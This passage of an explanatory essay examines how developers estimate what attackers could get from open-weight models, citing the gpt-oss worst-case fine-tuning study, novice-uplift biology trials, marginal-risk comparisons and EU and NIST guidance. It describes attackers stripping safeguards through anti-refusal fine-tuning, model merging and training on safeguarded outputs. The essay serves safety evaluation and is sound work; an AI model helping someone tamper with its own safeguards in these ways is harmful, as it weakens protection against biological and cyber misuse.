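2. So are the evaluator's training methods, tools and computing power.
3. The benchmark tracks real ability, so a model that scores low could give little help with the harmful task.
4. Nothing important changes after the test.
5. Therefore no attacker will get much more out of the model than the score suggests.

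If each of the four premises had a 90% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%. The conclusion can still be true if a premise is false, because an evaluator with mediocre data but far better training software than any attacker may still get the higher score. But the evaluator then has to argue that the advantage outweighs the shortfall, which can't be determined from the score alone.

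### Whether the evaluator has better data and training

OpenAI probably had better data and training than most attackers would. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of OpenAI's datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. Few attackers could pay specialists to choose topics and check answers, or afford a seven-figure training run. The result is therefore likely too high an estimate of the capability a novice or small group could reach. It may be too high for any attacker if the training items resembled the test and raised the model's score more than its ability.

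One reply is that a worst-case test is meant to be generous to the attacker. Developers can still release a model later if they overestimated its danger, but they cannot recall weights they have already released. The gap in access has also narrowed, because anyone can now generate data with a strong open-weight model such as GLM-5.2. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that safeguards on closed models reduce but do not end the use of their outputs to train other models.

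But ample computing power does not make up for missing data, such as the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. To look for signs that extra biology text would help, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. After the same anti-refusal training, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore get no quick gains from further training on biology text.

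This is weak evidence about the filtered documents, because halving a large body of ordinary biology probably leaves most facts in place, while a filter can remove the only documents that contain a particular fact. O'Brien and colleagues' filters did lower scores on hazardous biology.

Attackers can also change a model in ways that the evaluator did not try, since testing every combination of methods and settings is impractical. Tse and colleagues list seven kinds of modification besides fine-tuning, including merging models and compressing them. Casper and colleagues point out that research on tampering has concentrated on fine-tuning, and that results can depend heavily on the settings of a single run.

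The number of attempts matters too. Wallace and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge, instead of 12, to solve 75% of them. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computers might be able to make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live network would probably be noticed long before then. An attacker whose failures go unnoticed can therefore get more out of the same model. In biology, Wallace and colleagues found that running the model repeatedly and taking its most common answer did not help.

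### Whether a low score means little help

A low score is reassuring only if the test is no harder than the harmful task. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, recommends that evaluators use proxy tasks at least as easy as the real-world outcomes they represent. The advice is for teams that test safeguards, but it applies equally to capability tests. If a model cannot explain why a loaf came out dense, it probably cannot run a bakery, but a model that fails an exam on the chemistry of gluten might still help someone bake bread.

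Comparisons with experts can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI's High level in biology concerns help for novices, but OpenAI's tests for that level compare the model with experts. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report that experts scored 22.2% on a virology troubleshooting test, while novices with ordinary internet access scored 5.1%. A model that scored 15% would fall short of the experts but still answer about three times as many questions correctly as the novices.

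However, most of that model's answers would be wrong, and a novice could not easily tell which. An expert baseline is therefore a reasonable rough standard for reliability, but a model that scores just below it may still be useful to a beginner.

NIST also warns of the opposite error, in which a benchmark that is easy to run suggests a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. Two trials published in February 2026 are relevant because they measured what novices achieved with help from models.

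### Two trials with novices

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them computer-based problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. They worked either with the internet only or with the internet and several leading models from mid-2025. With the models, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

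The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, the collection that ProtocolQA comes from, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants sometimes failed to rely on a model when it was right. Novices with models did better than the best model alone on *Humanity's Last Exam*, scoring 27.8% against 21.1%, but a few participants had found questions from that test online.

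On a long virology exercise, the models did not improve novices' scores, which averaged 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key research paper, which they suggest left less for the models to contribute. The evidence is weak, because participants' instructions lacked a section by mistake and the models refused some requests. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that a model can manage without training on a document if it has that document in its input, and a person who has the right document may likewise need a model less.

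The second trial took place in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for eight weeks. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. They chose these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, including ProtocolQA. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, and the main measure was completion of the three core tasks.

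Only four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. High benchmark scores did not translate into success in the laboratory in this trial.

The trial had only nine successes, however, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three quarters. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

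The models seem to have helped people start tasks more than finish them. When participants needed exact genetic sequences or materials, the models often gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did not do noticeably better on the task that Hong and colleagues examined most closely.

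The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in their participants and in how they defined success. The computer-based study scored each question separately, while the laboratory trial's main measure required people to complete three difficult tasks.

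Benchmark scores therefore seem to be a poor guide to what a beginner will achieve in a laboratory, and a somewhat better guide to work at a computer. Neither trial tested a model fine-tuned on hazardous material, and today's models are much stronger. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Skilled users might also get more from the same model because they can recognise its mistakes.

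### What can change after the test

The data available to attackers improves after the test. Someone who fine-tunes gpt-oss today can generate training data with a better public model than OpenAI had in 2025. But that attacker could often start from a stronger model too, and would then have little reason to choose gpt-oss. Old worst-case results therefore matter less as better open-weight models appear. They still matter for people who can only afford to train smaller models, since better data could make those models more capable.

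Another company might also improve the model and publish the result. In a footnote to its review, METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights. The start-up might mean no harm, but a novice could then download a model that only a well-funded organisation could have made. OpenAI's threat model did not cover this case, and a test based on what attackers can train themselves would miss it.

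Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the whole range of later versions of a model. Suppose that only 1% of serious attempts at specialised training beat the evaluator's score. If 300 teams tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The numbers are invented. Most people who download a model will never make such an attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive even to remove safeguards, and it identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. But if one of these attackers publishes an improved version of a model, others can use it without having the same skill.

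### Comparing a release with its rivals

A developer may also want to know, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, how much a release adds to what attackers can already get. This is called the release's marginal risk.

For a fair comparison, the evaluator would fine-tune every model as well as possible. If $F_{\text{new}}$ is the new model's score after such training and $F_j$ is that of rival $j$, the marginal gain is

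$$M = F_{\text{new}} - \max_j F_j$$

OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. Suppose a new model improves from 45 to 55 with fine-tuning, and the best rival scores 50 as released. The new model appears to lead by 5 points. But if the rival would also gain 10 points from fine-tuning, the new model would trail by 5 when both are fine-tuned.

This bias makes a release look worse than it is, so it strengthens a finding that the release adds little. Wallace and colleagues likewise argue that a rival that beats the fine-tuned gpt-oss is probably more capable. But they also acknowledge underestimating the rivals' worst-case capabilities, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how dangerous open-weight models already were.

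Comparing all the models as released can hide a real advance, even though it looks fairer. Suppose fine-tuning would raise a new model's score from 45 to 60 and a rival's only from 50 to 52. The new model trails by 5 points as released but leads by 8 after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with its rivals as released, but that comparison cannot show whether gpt-oss is unusually easy to improve.

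Fine-tuning the rival models on the same data would make the comparison fairer, but not entirely equal. OpenAI aimed its synthetic protocols at a weakness of its own model, and a rival might need different data. The developer also knows its own model best and has probably already adapted its training software to it. Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model. As a partial substitute, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a product that appears to combine DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

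A series of releases can together become dangerous even if each one passes a fair marginal comparison. If the best public model scores 40, the danger level is 60 and each new release adds 3 points, the seventh release exceeds that level even though no single increase looks large. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

### Which decision each estimate serves

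An estimate of the ceiling is most useful to a developer deciding whether to release weights. If the score stays well below a dangerous level even in a generous test, and the test's premises hold up, release is easier to defend. A high score shows that at least one team with those resources can reach that score. Low scores are weaker evidence. The machine learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

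A realistic estimate covers what particular groups are likely to achieve with their skills and budgets. Governments need it to decide how much to spend on measures such as screening DNA orders or securing hospital networks. The estimate depends on the number of attackers as well as their ability. If a model raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% for each of 1,000 novices, it would add one expected success, the same as if it raised the chance from 10% to 60% for each of two skilled teams. A test of the most a model can do would reveal only the danger from the skilled teams, and a trial with novices might be too small to detect the danger from novices.

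A marginal comparison helps decide whether withholding one model would make much difference. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because developers have few ways to intervene after releasing weights. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the net new harm is limited. This marginal claim would be compatible with a high level of danger from all open-weight models together.

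### Reporting results by attacker type

Developers often leave it unclear which attackers their tests represent. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) examined the published safety policies of 12 developers. The company Magic gives one of the most specific descriptions of an attacker, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million for computing. Others use labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in the weapons or cyber category. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no such descriptions.

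Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would fix the description before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The description would also settle practical choices, such as whether a success must come within five attempts or within 100.

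The table shows what a report on this basis might look like for a harmless task, diagnosing cheesemaking problems. All the details are invented, and the scores are percentages of correct diagnoses.

| | Novice | Skilled team | Well-funded organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One beginner | Four people, including one cheesemaker | Thirty people, many of them specialists |
| Time and money | One month, $1,000 | Six months, $100,000 | Two years, $10 million |
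| Model | Best modified version online | Their own fine-tuned version | Their own heavily retrained version |
| Training data | None of their own | Synthetic items that a public model wrote from public manuals | Private records, expert items and checked synthetic items |
| People without a model | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| Model alone | 45 | 56 | 63 |
| People with the model | 28 | 58 | 72 |

The organisation scores highest, but the model adds only 12 points to what its people could do without it, compared with 18 for the novice and 23 for the skilled team. A single worst-case score of 63 for the model alone would not show these differences, and it would be too high for the novice and too low for the organisation.

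Attackers can share models, so the columns are not independent. If the skilled team published its version, the novice could use a model that scores 56 instead of 45. The evaluator would then have to update the novice's results even though the novice had learned nothing. A report should therefore state which modified versions were publicly available at the time of the test.

Much of this is affordable. An evaluator who has already built a full training set can make a version for the skilled team by using a public generator and leaving out the expert items and checks. The main added cost is another training run. Measuring the last row costs much more because it requires trials with people, and in hazardous fields evaluators may be unable to recruit a realistic well-funded organisation. They could still report the other rows and say that they did not measure the last one.

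Publishing such detail in a hazardous field could show attackers which resources would help them most. NIST suggests that developers may need to limit how much they share, for example by giving sensitive details only to national security authorities. A public report could still describe the assumed attackers and give broad results.

### What official guidance asks for

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix of the European Union's code of practice as requiring elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the expected use of the model. The examples include fine-tuning. These two requirements can conflict, since state-of-the-art training far exceeds what a novice could do. A sensible way to satisfy both is to test at the level of the strongest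 plausible attacker and report results for weaker attackers separately.

The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines elicitation as work that helps measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". The word "likely" makes this somewhat less demanding than measuring the maximum possible capability. The chapter also counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model that developers must assess for risks. It suggests that developers document how their test conditions differ from the real world. For a worst-case test, this should include differences in training data.

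The chapter is more specific about people who might attack a developer's own systems, describing outside attackers who do not work for a state as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar description of the people who might fine-tune a model would make test results much easier to interpret.

NIST's voluntary guidance comes closer to addressing unequal resources. NIST advises evaluators to maximise performance, including by fine-tuning, and to consider any gap between their own resources and an attacker's when they interpret the results. If a team testing safeguards is weaker than the attackers it represents, NIST suggests giving it more resources or an easier task. An evaluator with poor training data could similarly compensate by giving the target model relevant source documents during the test. In Lin and colleagues'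 tests on financial filings, this worked better than any of the training data.

NIST also acknowledges that organisations may not be able to reproduce an attacker's time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge, and that realistic attempts to do so can be dangerous or unethical. Under its guidance, which was still a draft in January 2025, evaluators decide how large an adjustment to make.

Most developers of open-weight models report no tampering tests, and Casper and colleagues found no standard procedure for them, so there is still little to adjust for these models. Some researchers measure resistance in tokens, others in training steps, computing power or effort, and no one yet knows which kinds of attack a test must include. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, evaluators may miss serious risks, and developers may have an incentive to add safeguards that only make the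 results look better.
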